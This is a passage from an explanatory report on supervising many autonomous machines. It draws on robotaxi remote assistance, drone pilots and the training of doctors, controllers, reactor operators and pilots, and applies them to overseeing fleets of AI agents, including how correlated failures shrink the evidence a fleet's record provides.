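An agent could also finish a whole repair and present all its changes together, so that the engineer makes one large decision instead of ten smaller ones. This would reduce interruptions and might reveal a harmful combination of individually harmless changes. But if the agent makes the changes as it goes, the first mistake may go unnoticed for ten steps, and the engineer may skim a long list of changes. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure the effect. The experiment in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* supports sending people fewer, selected cases, but it doesn't show that larger cases help.

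Reid and colleagues propose limiting how much each reviewer handles and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed that limit. To set the limit, an operator could use another of their suggestions and test reviewers on the same past cases twice, once with ample time and once at the normal pace of a shift, preferably with different reviewers each time so that nobody remembers the answers. If reviewers find 90% of the known faults in the first test and 60% in the second, the workload is causing them to miss a third of the faults they could otherwise catch.

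## How do robotaxi and drone operators supervise many vehicles at once?

Robotaxi companies can run thousands of cars with a few dozen people on call because the cars send an alert when they need help, so nobody has to watch them all. This is the best-documented case of a few people overseeing many autonomous machines, largely because the failures happen on public streets, where police, city officials and other drivers see them.

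### The car asks, a person advises, the car decides

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff help driverless vehicles from a distance, a practice the industry calls remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains the procedure for driverless trucks, and the other companies' letters describe much the same one.

In an example from Motional's letter, a robotaxi reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. It stops and sends an assistant the details of the situation and a plan for getting through. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and follows the suggestion only if it can do so safely.

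The assistants generally don't steer the cars. Tesla is the main exception. Its staff can drive a stuck car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says it has never used it outside training.

If nobody answers, the vehicle is supposed to reach a safe state by itself. For example, an Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. If Motional's staff can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send somebody to it.

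In the terms used earlier, this is close to prior approval when the car requests help, and there is little or no human involvement when it doesn't. The car's software determines which situations count as exceptions.

### Why 43 to 1 is not a monitoring ratio

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published in February. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. (Oddly, Waymo's letter to Markey gives both numbers and then treats operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.)

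This isn't a supervision ratio in the sense used so far, because the assistants aren't responsible for noticing when a car goes wrong. Waymo says they don't continuously monitor any vehicle. An assistant handles a request from one car, typically in seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next request from any car. The 70 also include a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

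Only some of the 3,000 vehicles are driving at any one time. The fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. That ratio would be higher at busy times.

Waymo's fleet has since grown to over 3,800 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which repeats the earlier figure of 70 assistants. That would be about 54 vehicles per assistant, but the two figures come from different months, and Waymo may have added staff.

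Even an up-to-date ratio wouldn't show how much help the cars need, because 43 vehicles per assistant is consistent with very different rates of requests. If a request takes 30 seconds and the assistants spend half their time on requests, they answer 4,200 an hour, or about one for every six miles the fleet drives. If they spend 1% of their time on requests, they answer about one for every 280 miles.

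The headcount also leaves out people who finish jobs that the assistants can't. When a passenger falls asleep and doesn't respond to a voice over the car's speakers, company rules often require the assistant to call 911. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months in Austin. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to the hospital, but each one ties up an emergency crew. Companies also pay nearby gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. A fleet of software agents could look lightly staffed for the same reason, if customers or another department finish or fix its work.

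### What seven companies told a senator

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) would disclose how often people step in.

Their letters give several reasons. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and adds that a raw count of requests would reveal little, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. May Mobility says that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but that doesn't show whether the total went up or down.

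Waymo's objection to raw counts is fair, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would largely address the objection, and the letters don't include it either.

The companies were more open about transmission delays, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figure. The reported one-way averages ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported 100 to 140, Waymo reported 150 for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, and Motional reported 300 from the car to the assistant. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

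These delays matter for Tesla's direct control of a car. They probably matter little when an assistant advises a car that has already stopped, since reading and answering the question takes seconds. The wait for a free assistant can be far longer, but the report gives no figures for it.

Zoox's letter describes a sensible way to keep that wait short. The company tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. When they are overstretched, it can add staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. The number of available assistants therefore limits how many robotaxis can operate.

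### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A case in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says the car was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

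The car's ability to reject advice didn't help, probably because its question was about the signals themselves, so it may have had little basis for overruling the answer. If an assistant instead suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors give it a reason to refuse. This case shows that a human check of this kind can make things worse, because the car had already done the right thing by stopping.

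Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The lack of a licence seems unlikely, because the assistant was in Michigan and the office found that Waymo's staff without US licences work overseas. A normal transmission delay wouldn't explain the mistake, since the signals were still active when the car moved off. Inattention, a poor view or a confusing screen are all possible. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't give a probable cause.

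Waymo said in December that a software issue contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). It recalled 3,067 vehicles that month to update their software, but the January incident came after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March.

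The Austin school district reported many of these incidents, and the bus in the January case had cameras that record passing vehicles. Remote assistants who only answer requests have no reason to check on a car that passes a bus without requesting help. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator told driverless-car companies that some vehicles were driving through emergency scenes and ignoring flares and cones, according to the Los Angeles Times. The same gap in oversight may be part of the cause.

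### When the lights went out in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But they sometimes sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

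Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, reports that some lights were out from noon but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

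Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point. By California's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

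SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the event. Only 829 were in the area, so that figure must include cars that stopped more than once. According to the authority, at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

The city's dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its emergency services hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's staff had yet to answer either the car's request for advice or the city's request to move the car.

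### How many requests are too many?

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long each one took, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that every assistant on duty is free, and that many cars ask at the same moment. Then

requests answered in time = assistants × time allowed / time per request

The table uses the 70 assistants from February 2026 and California's two-minute threshold.

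| Time per request | Requests answered within two minutes | Time to answer one request from each of 829 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 280 | 6 minutes |
| 1 minute | 140 | 12 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 24 minutes |

At one minute per request, the 141st car would wait more than two minutes. This estimate is optimistic, because the 70 assistants also serve other cities, and Waymo sends each request only to someone trained for that type. A car that has been helped may also reach another dark traffic light a few streets later and need help again.

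As in the queueing model earlier, requests that arrive together can overwhelm a team large enough for the average load. If all 7,000 crossings that day took place in the six hours before the suspension, and each produced a one-minute request, 20 people could have handled the average load. But if half of the crossings fell in the final hour, the requests would have occupied 58 people at a time, most of the worldwide team.

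Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits the timeline, since Waymo knew about the power cut hours before the surge and could have kept many cars out of the queue by suspending the service earlier. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study described earlier, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

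Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole area as having no power. Cars in such an area no longer need to send these requests, according to a company manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

This should prevent the same backlog by replacing hundreds of small human decisions with one that covers a whole area. The cars probably handle dark junctions well enough for this to be an improvement. But nobody will now catch a car that misjudges one, and if staff mark the wrong area, every car in it will get the same wrong information.

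Having robotaxis send fewer questions to human assistants may not clear a jam that has already formed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to work out which to move first. Assistants who deal with one car at a time may never see that problem.

### More than 100 cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes videos of other vehicles running into stalled cars.

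Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. If so, stopping was part of the problem. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that stopped without pulling over, some of them in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

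One passenger told City News Service that he was trapped for nearly two hours and couldn't get through on the car's emergency system, according to *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. His video shows the system repeatedly disconnecting his calls. China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

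Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to one assistant, it would have had about 23 assistants on duty, with four or five stranded cars each. Baidu's actual staffing may be very different, so this estimate doesn't show whether Chinese companies use more people or fewer. But it suggests that Waymo's ratio leaves little capacity to help passengers when a tenth of a fleet stops together.

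### Why drone numbers look higher

In the Wing experiment described earlier, each pilot oversaw 80 to 100 simulated delivery drones, about twice as many machines per person as at Waymo. The comparison is rough because Wing's figure was a target in a simulator, while Waymo's comes from a fleet that carries passengers. The comparison also doesn't show how many pilots a delivery company has on duty, and the default American rule for small drones is still one drone per pilot.

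The jobs also differ, as Wing's pilots kept track of the whole operation, while Waymo's assistants wait for questions from individual cars. Each drone pilot therefore had more machines than a Waymo assistant, yet did more of what this reference calls supervision. The pilots could manage partly because pausing for bad weather was a single decision for the whole fleet. Waymo's new power-cut setting is similarly a single decision for its cars.

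### What software agents could borrow

Controls that act on a whole fleet carry over most easily to AI agents. A company with 1,000 agents could raise an alert when many of them ask similar questions, as Waymo now does, and stop assigning new work when its supervisors are busy, much as Zoox can do with its cars. It should also review its approval rules as the fleet grows, since a rule that suits 50 agents may produce more requests than supervisors can handle with 1,000.

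Stopping is less reliable. A car can usually stop for a few minutes without doing much harm while an assistant decides what to do. Pausing an agent that drafts reports is even safer, but pausing one halfway through a network repair may not be. Operators would also need to test what happens when all their agents stop together, because hundreds of cars stopping at once have blocked ambulances, even though a single stopped car was harmless.

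Requests from a car are also easier to answer than requests from a software agent. An assistant can often look at the scene and reply in seconds, and Waymo can test its staff on each type of request. A software agent's request could be about anything, and a supervisor might have to read a long record before answering sensibly. If an assistant can get a yes-or-no question about a school bus wrong, harder questions under the same time pressure will probably lead to more mistakes.

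People in a city can also see a stalled car, but a stalled or misbehaving agent inside a bank may be invisible to everyone outside it. California's two-minute definition lets its regulator count stalls. Even so, Waymo at first claimed that its figures for the power cut were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how little the company had told the commission three weeks after the event. A regulator of hospitals or power companies could set a similar threshold for agents waiting on a person, but it would have to require reports, because outsiders wouldn't see the stalled agents and ask about them.

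## How do hospitals, control rooms and airlines supervise new staff?

In jobs where a beginner's mistake can kill someone, a newcomer usually starts by working beside one experienced person who can take over at once. One supervisor may sometimes oversee up to four people, but mostly when the work is simpler or the staff are already qualified. Supervision loosens task by task, as an authorized person records that the newcomer can manage with less of it. The rules described here are American, and other countries use different numbers.

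### Resident doctors

A resident is a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty, which takes three to seven years in the United States. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the training programmes. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) define three levels of supervision:

- direct supervision, in which the supervising doctor is in the room for the key parts of the work or, in some specialties, follows it live by video
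- indirect supervision, in which the doctor isn't watching but is immediately available to advise or to come and supervise directly
- oversight, in which the doctor reviews the work afterwards and gives feedback

First-year residents must start under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's ability and how ill the patient is, so the same resident may work alone with one patient and under close watch with the next. Residents must know the limits of their authority, and each programme must set out when they have to contact a senior doctor, which is an escalation policy of the kind discussed earlier.

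Several people evaluate each resident, including colleagues and patients. A committee with at least three faculty members reviews the evaluations every six months and advises the programme director, who makes the final decision on promotion. At the end of the residency, the director must verify that the resident is ready to practise autonomously.

The council's three levels don't specify how many residents one doctor can supervise, but the payment rules of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, set a limit for some clinics. Medicare normally pays a teaching doctor only if the doctor is present for the key part of a resident's work. In these clinics, the doctor can instead direct up to four residents from nearby, if the visits are fairly simple and each resident has more than six months' training. The doctor can have no other responsibilities at the time and, even when supervising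 four residents, must go over every case with the resident who handled it, during the visit or immediately after it.

The council is revising its requirements. A September draft, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), keeps the three levels and would make every programme write down when it requires direct supervision. It also seems to drop the general rule that first-year residents start under direct supervision, which would leave more to each programme's own policy.

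### Anaesthesia

One doctor often directs anaesthesia in several operating theatres at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or another qualified person stays with each patient. Medicare pays for this "medical direction" of up to four patients at a time. eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (1995), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lists seven duties that the doctor owes to every one of them. The doctor must

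- examine the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anaesthesia plan
- take part personally in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking them up where these apply
- make sure that qualified people do the rest
- check on the patient at frequent intervals
- remain present and available for emergencies
- provide the care the patient needs afterwards

These duties limit the number of patients as much as the cap does. If four operations are due to start at 8:00 and the doctor needs 15 minutes to help anaesthetise each patient, the fourth patient has to wait until 8:45. A hospital that wants one doctor to cover four theatres therefore has to stagger the operations, but two patients could still need the doctor urgently at the same time.

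Medicare still pays when a doctor is involved in more than four operations at once, but at a lower rate. The limit is tighter for trainees, since a related rule gives a teaching doctor the full fee for no more than two residents' cases at a time. Unlike the other arrangements described here, the cap of four doesn't depend on how new the staff are, so a nurse with 20 years' experience counts towards it just as a recent graduate does.

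### Air traffic controllers

Trainee air traffic controllers direct real aircraft while an instructor is plugged into the same control position. The instructor is responsible for that position and can't have other duties during the session. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these rules in its order *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024), which was still in force in April 2026.

Each trainee has a supervisor and usually two or three instructors, who together must give more than half of the training. The instructor talks through each session with the trainee as soon as possible afterwards and writes a report by the end of the shift. At least once a month, the supervisor watches the trainee work on every position they are learning, and the whole team meets monthly to discuss progress.

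Every position has a target time, which is the most training a person may normally have before a final test. The trainee must take the test on reaching the target, but can take it earlier if most of the team, including the supervisor, agrees. The test happens in normal traffic, and the trainee must perform satisfactorily on every part of the job. The supervisor uses questions or a simulator to cover anything that doesn't come up. A trainee with a 200-hour target who needs longer may get up to 40 extra hours, but only if the team reasonably expects them to succeed. Otherwise the supervisor suspends the training, and a board reviews whether the trainee had a fair chance.

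The 200 hours require at least 200 hours of an instructor's time, and the instructor must normally have been fully certified at that facility for at least a year. Instructors also have to pass a test of their teaching and have it evaluated every year. A new controller has to qualify on several positions, and the FAA says full certification can take more than two years. According to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan*, the FAA hired 2,028 trainees and lost 1,460 people from the workforce in the 2025 financial year. Those losses include retirements and resignations as well as people who failed their training, so they don't give a failure rate.

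FAA's *Air Traffic Familiarization/Currency Requirements for En Route/Terminal/System Operations Facilities* require certified controllers to stay in practice by working every position they are certified for each calendar month. Those who lapse for less than 30 days may be able to requalify without training. After a longer lapse on the 200-hour position, they would need up to 100 hours with an instructor, and after 120 days up to 200 hours plus classroom and simulator work. Under FAA's *Notice JO 7210.945 Currency*, time spent teaching doesn't count as practice, so instructors must also handle traffic themselves. That should protect them from the loss of skill that Bainbridge saw in people who only watch a machine work.

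### Reactor operators and airline pilots

Under Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, a trainee may work the controls of a US nuclear power reactor only under the direction, and in the presence, of a licensed operator. The trainee must make at least five significant control movements that change the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant itself or a suitable simulator, but the rules don't set a number of weeks for supervised practice. The commission, not the employer, grants the licence after a written exam and an operating test.

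The licence lasts six years, but operators take an operating test every year and a written exam about every two. They must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who work fewer shifts must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before they can resume the job alone.

US airlines supervise new first officers even though they generally need 1,500 hours of flying before they join, or somewhat less with military or university training. Part 121 of the FAA's regulations requires them to make their first airline flights on a new type of aircraft with a check pilot, an experienced pilot whom the airline and the FAA have approved to judge others. For a jet, the basic requirement is 25 hours, although extra take-offs and landings can replace up to half of that. Pilots must then fly 100 hours on the type within 120 days to consolidate what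 they have learned.

Some limits continue after the check pilot leaves. While a first officer has fewer than 100 hours on the type, the captain has to make the take-off or landing in difficult conditions such as poor visibility or a strong crosswind, unless the captain is a check pilot. Captains also take a proficiency check at least once a year, and first officers at least every two years. (Many airlines use an alternative training programme that the FAA has approved, with somewhat different intervals.)

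| Job | Ratio | Length of close supervision | Who signs off | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident doctors | No general ratio; up to 4 per doctor in some clinics after six months | Varies by task; training lasts three to seven years | Programme director, with a committee's advice | Specialty boards reassess the doctors they certify |
| Anaesthesia staff | Up to 4 patients per doctor; 2 at the full fee if residents are treating them | No end date | The doctor records having met the conditions for each patient | None in the payment rule |
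| Air traffic controllers | 1 trainee per instructor | Target hours for each position; over two years in all for some | Supervisor, after the final test | Monthly practice; retraining and a new test after a long lapse |
| Reactor operators | In the presence of a licensed operator | No set period | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operating test every year; written exam about every two years |
| Airline pilots | 1 new pilot per check pilot | Usually 25 hours for a jet | Check pilot; an FAA inspector also observes new captains | At least yearly for captains, every two years for first officers |

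### Entrustment, one task at a time

Medicine has gone furthest in deciding task by task whether trainees may work alone. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that training programmes should list the activities that make up a doctor's job and decide separately when to entrust each one to a trainee. Unlike an exam mark, which records past performance, entrustment is a formal decision that the trainee may now do that task with a stated, lower level of supervision.

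One example is a resident learning to insert a central line, a thin tube that runs through a large vein to just above the heart. Doctors use it to give strong drugs, and a mistake inserting it can puncture an artery, collapse a lung or cause a serious infection.

A trainee doctor learning to insert lines first watches others and practises on a dummy. She then inserts lines under direct supervision, with a senior doctor at the bedside who stops her if the needle goes the wrong way and notes after each attempt how much help she needed. Once several supervisors have found nothing to correct, the programme may entrust her with the task under indirect supervision, where she works unwatched but a senior doctor stays close by and checks the result. Later she inserts lines on a night shift, and somebody reviews the cases afterwards. At the last stage, she supervises a first-year resident inserting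 lines.

A trainee who is allowed to insert lines alone still needs separate approval to put in a chest drain alone. She may also be supervised more closely again. If a patient's blood doesn't clot properly, a sensible supervisor will come back to the bedside, however many lines she has inserted.

Results alone are weak evidence for such a decision. If one in ten of her attempts went badly, she would still have a 35% chance of completing ten in a row without trouble (0.9^10). Supervisors therefore also look at whether she prepares properly, reports her own errors and calls for help before she is in difficulty. A skilled resident who hides mistakes is a poor candidate for working alone, because nobody will hear about them.

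Supervisors judge these things differently. One may clear her after five lines and another after 15, and supervisors on a busy ward have a reason to decide early. Reviewing several people's assessments together, as the council's committees do, should even out some of these differences, but it can't make up for supervisors who never watched properly.

### What closer supervision achieves

Having an anaesthesia doctor cover more operations at once seems to harm patients, even within Medicare's limit of four. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, studied major operations other than heart surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. For each operation, they calculated the average number of cases the doctor was covering, so an hour with two cases followed by an hour with four would average three. They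 then matched patients with similar characteristics and compared 578,815 of them.

Among patients whose doctor covered between one and two cases, 5.06% died or had a major complication within 30 days. The rate was 5.25% with two to three cases and 5.75% with three to four. The busiest group had about 69 more deaths or major complications per 10,000 patients than the first. This difference is small for each patient but adds up across a hospital system that handles hundreds of thousands.

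The researchers didn't assign doctors to patients at random, so something else could explain part of the difference. For example, a hospital that is short of anaesthesia doctors may also be short of nurses. But if managers give the easiest patients to the doctors who have the most to cover, the real harm would be greater than the study found. The study is about how much a supervisor has to cover at once, so it provides little evidence about how much help new staff need.

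*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports a less clear result from a trial with residents, which covered 22 senior doctors and 1,259 patients at a large teaching hospital in Boston. Each senior doctor spent one period joining the residents' daily rounds of patients already on the ward, and another available but away from those rounds. The order of the two periods was random.

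In one trial, residents' teams made 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when a senior doctor joined their rounds and 107.6 when one didn't. This 15% difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), so the trial didn't show that closer supervision reduces errors, though it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With the senior doctor there, first-year residents spoke less on rounds, for 55 minutes on average instead of 64, and reported having less autonomy. The senior doctors rated the quality of care higher when they had been present. The error counts don't clearly support those ratings, so supervisors' own impressions seem a poor way to judge whether their supervision works.

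The two studies are compatible. Finn and colleagues compared good supervision with slightly closer supervision, on wards where help was always within reach and a decision could often wait an hour. Under anaesthesia a patient can deteriorate within minutes, so it matters much more if the supervisor is in another theatre. Providing a supervisor within reach where there was none probably does far more good than adding hours from one who is already available.

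Close supervision may also postpone some mistakes instead of preventing them, because people who seldom make decisions get little practice at it. A study of young drivers gives this some support. Most US states now lift restrictions on new drivers in stages. They first drive with an adult, then alone but not late at night or with a car full of friends, and finally without restrictions. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared states with and without such programmes from 1986 to 2007.

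Under the strictest programmes, 16-year-olds had 26% fewer fatal crashes, but 18-year-olds had 12% more. For all ages from 16 to 19 together, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The 18-year-olds may have had too little practice with night driving and passengers, or more teenagers may have waited until 18, when many states let them skip the programme, and so begun driving without a supervised stage. The rates are also per head of population, so some of the fall at 16 reflects less driving. The study can't separate these explanations, but it is a good reason to go on measuring after supervision ends, because an evaluation that stopped at 16 would have reported a clear success.

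### Ordinary office work

Most jobs have no equivalent of an instructor plugged into the trainee's position. A new accounts clerk typically has a probation period of three to six months, during which the employer can dismiss them more easily. The employer may let the clerk enter payments but not release them, and may require a second signature above a certain amount. These limits are mostly controls in the sense used earlier, because they cap the damage a newcomer can do even when nobody is watching.

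Managers of office staff also supervise more people. McKinsey's *How to identify the right 'spans of control' for your organization* (2017) suggests three to five direct reports for a manager who does much of the same work personally, and more than 15 where the work is highly standardised and staff mostly manage themselves. These figures are a consultancy's rules of thumb rather than experimental results, but they fit common experience.

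A manager with ten direct reports supervises them much less closely than a comparison with Medicare's limit of four may suggest. Even a manager who spent the whole week watching ten people in turn would see only a tenth of each person's work, and most managers spend part of the week in meetings. Offices can work this way because many of their mistakes are minor or reversible, and because colleagues, customers and auditors catch some of the others.

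### What the arrangements have in common

New staff in all these jobs start with a narrow range of work. An air traffic controller learns one position, a reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant, and a medical resident is allowed to perform some procedures independently before others. They take on more work by gaining further permissions, so a supervisor who has doubts about one task can withhold it without holding the person back elsewhere.

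Everyone also knows who the newcomer's supervisor is, and in the strictest cases that person has no competing duties. The controller's instructor can't take on other work during a session, and neither can the teaching doctor in the clinic with four residents. The ratio of supervisors to trainees means much less without this condition, because a supervisor who could closely supervise four trainees when free may not be supervising any of them while operating on a patient.

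Employers and regulators also record who approved a newcomer to do each task and on what evidence. Colleagues on the next shift can then check what the newcomer may do alone, and investigators can start from the record if the approval turns out to be a mistake. Offices often record only that somebody passed probation.

Periodic re-testing is strictest for reactor operators and pilots, whose most serious emergencies are too rare to keep them in practice. Certified air traffic controllers have to work every position each month and do 16 hours of national safety training a year, but they don't have to repeat the full test on a schedule. They may have to go back to an instructor after a long absence or poor performance. An office clerk may never be checked again after the first six months, even if the job changes completely.

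## Can AI agents be supervised as new staff are?

Organisations can supervise AI agents partly as they supervise new staff, by approving one task at a time and relaxing the checks as evidence builds up. The comparison is weakest on how much evidence good performance provides. If 1,000 trainees all do well, their training probably works, but 1,000 copies of one agent may provide no more evidence than 20 independent agents.

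### The case for the comparison

Kate Jones runs the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which four UK regulators work together. At a London conference in September 2026, she suggested treating AI as a new member of staff. According to Mondaq, she described it starting as an apprentice with narrow tasks and full checks, then becoming a colleague who helps with meaningful work, and finally an employee who works independently within a set remit. She said "we would never hire thousands of new employees", let them deal with customers and spend money, and think about supervision afterwards.

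Her argument applies even if agents don't resemble people. Hospitals and airlines loosen supervision in steps because they can't tell in advance how a newcomer will handle real work, and they can't watch everyone closely indefinitely. An operator that puts 50 agents on a mobile network has both problems.

Scientists, AI companies and officials took a similar view at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Their consensus report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on agents that proposes graduated autonomy, in which operators would relax approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability. The report does not specify how much evidence of reliability is enough. Firms want more certainty and have asked the UK forum for rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say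 UK regulators* (2026).

In some ways an agent is easier to assess than a person. A hospital may have to judge a resident on ten central line insertions, while an operator can run an agent through thousands of simulated jobs before giving it real ones. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 1% of jobs has a 90% chance of getting through ten tests without making one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests would cut that chance to 5%.

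The operator can also record every action an agent takes, whereas a senior doctor sees only part of a resident's day. And if the agents share a bad habit, one change to their instructions can reach every copy within minutes. A hospital would have to retrain its residents one by one. (The new instructions may introduce a fault of their own, and that will reach every copy just as quickly.)

### A thousand agents or twenty?

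Copying also makes a fleet's record weaker evidence than it looks. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent agents whose record would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their failures. If r is 0, one agent's failure does not help predict whether the others will fail. If r is 1, they all fail or succeed together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

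*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of the effective sample size. If each agent's result has variance v, the average of n independent results has variance v / n. If every pair of results has correlation r, the variance of the average rises to v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The effective sample size is v divided by this larger variance.

With 1,000 agents and r = 0.05, the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Adding 9,000 more agents barely changes this, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 / r, which is 20 here.

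| Correlation (r) | 50 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.63 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Measured correlations vary a lot. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5, both with web search, attempt each question 64 times in a test of research and tool use. The correlation between attempts at the same question was 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o, depending on difficulty, and 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5. GPT-5 got far more questions right, but its failures were more concentrated on the same questions.

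Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven smaller models to judge the same answers ten times each. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, correlations between a model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Copies of an agent don't always behave alike. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.077 between repeated runs on the same facts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times on each task and found that runs often diverged almost immediately and ended in different solutions.

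All these figures come from giving an agent the same task repeatedly. Agents in a fleet mostly work on different tasks, which should make r lower, perhaps much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero because a badly worded instruction can affect all the agents. The 0.05 in the example is an assumption that an operator should replace with an estimate from its own records.

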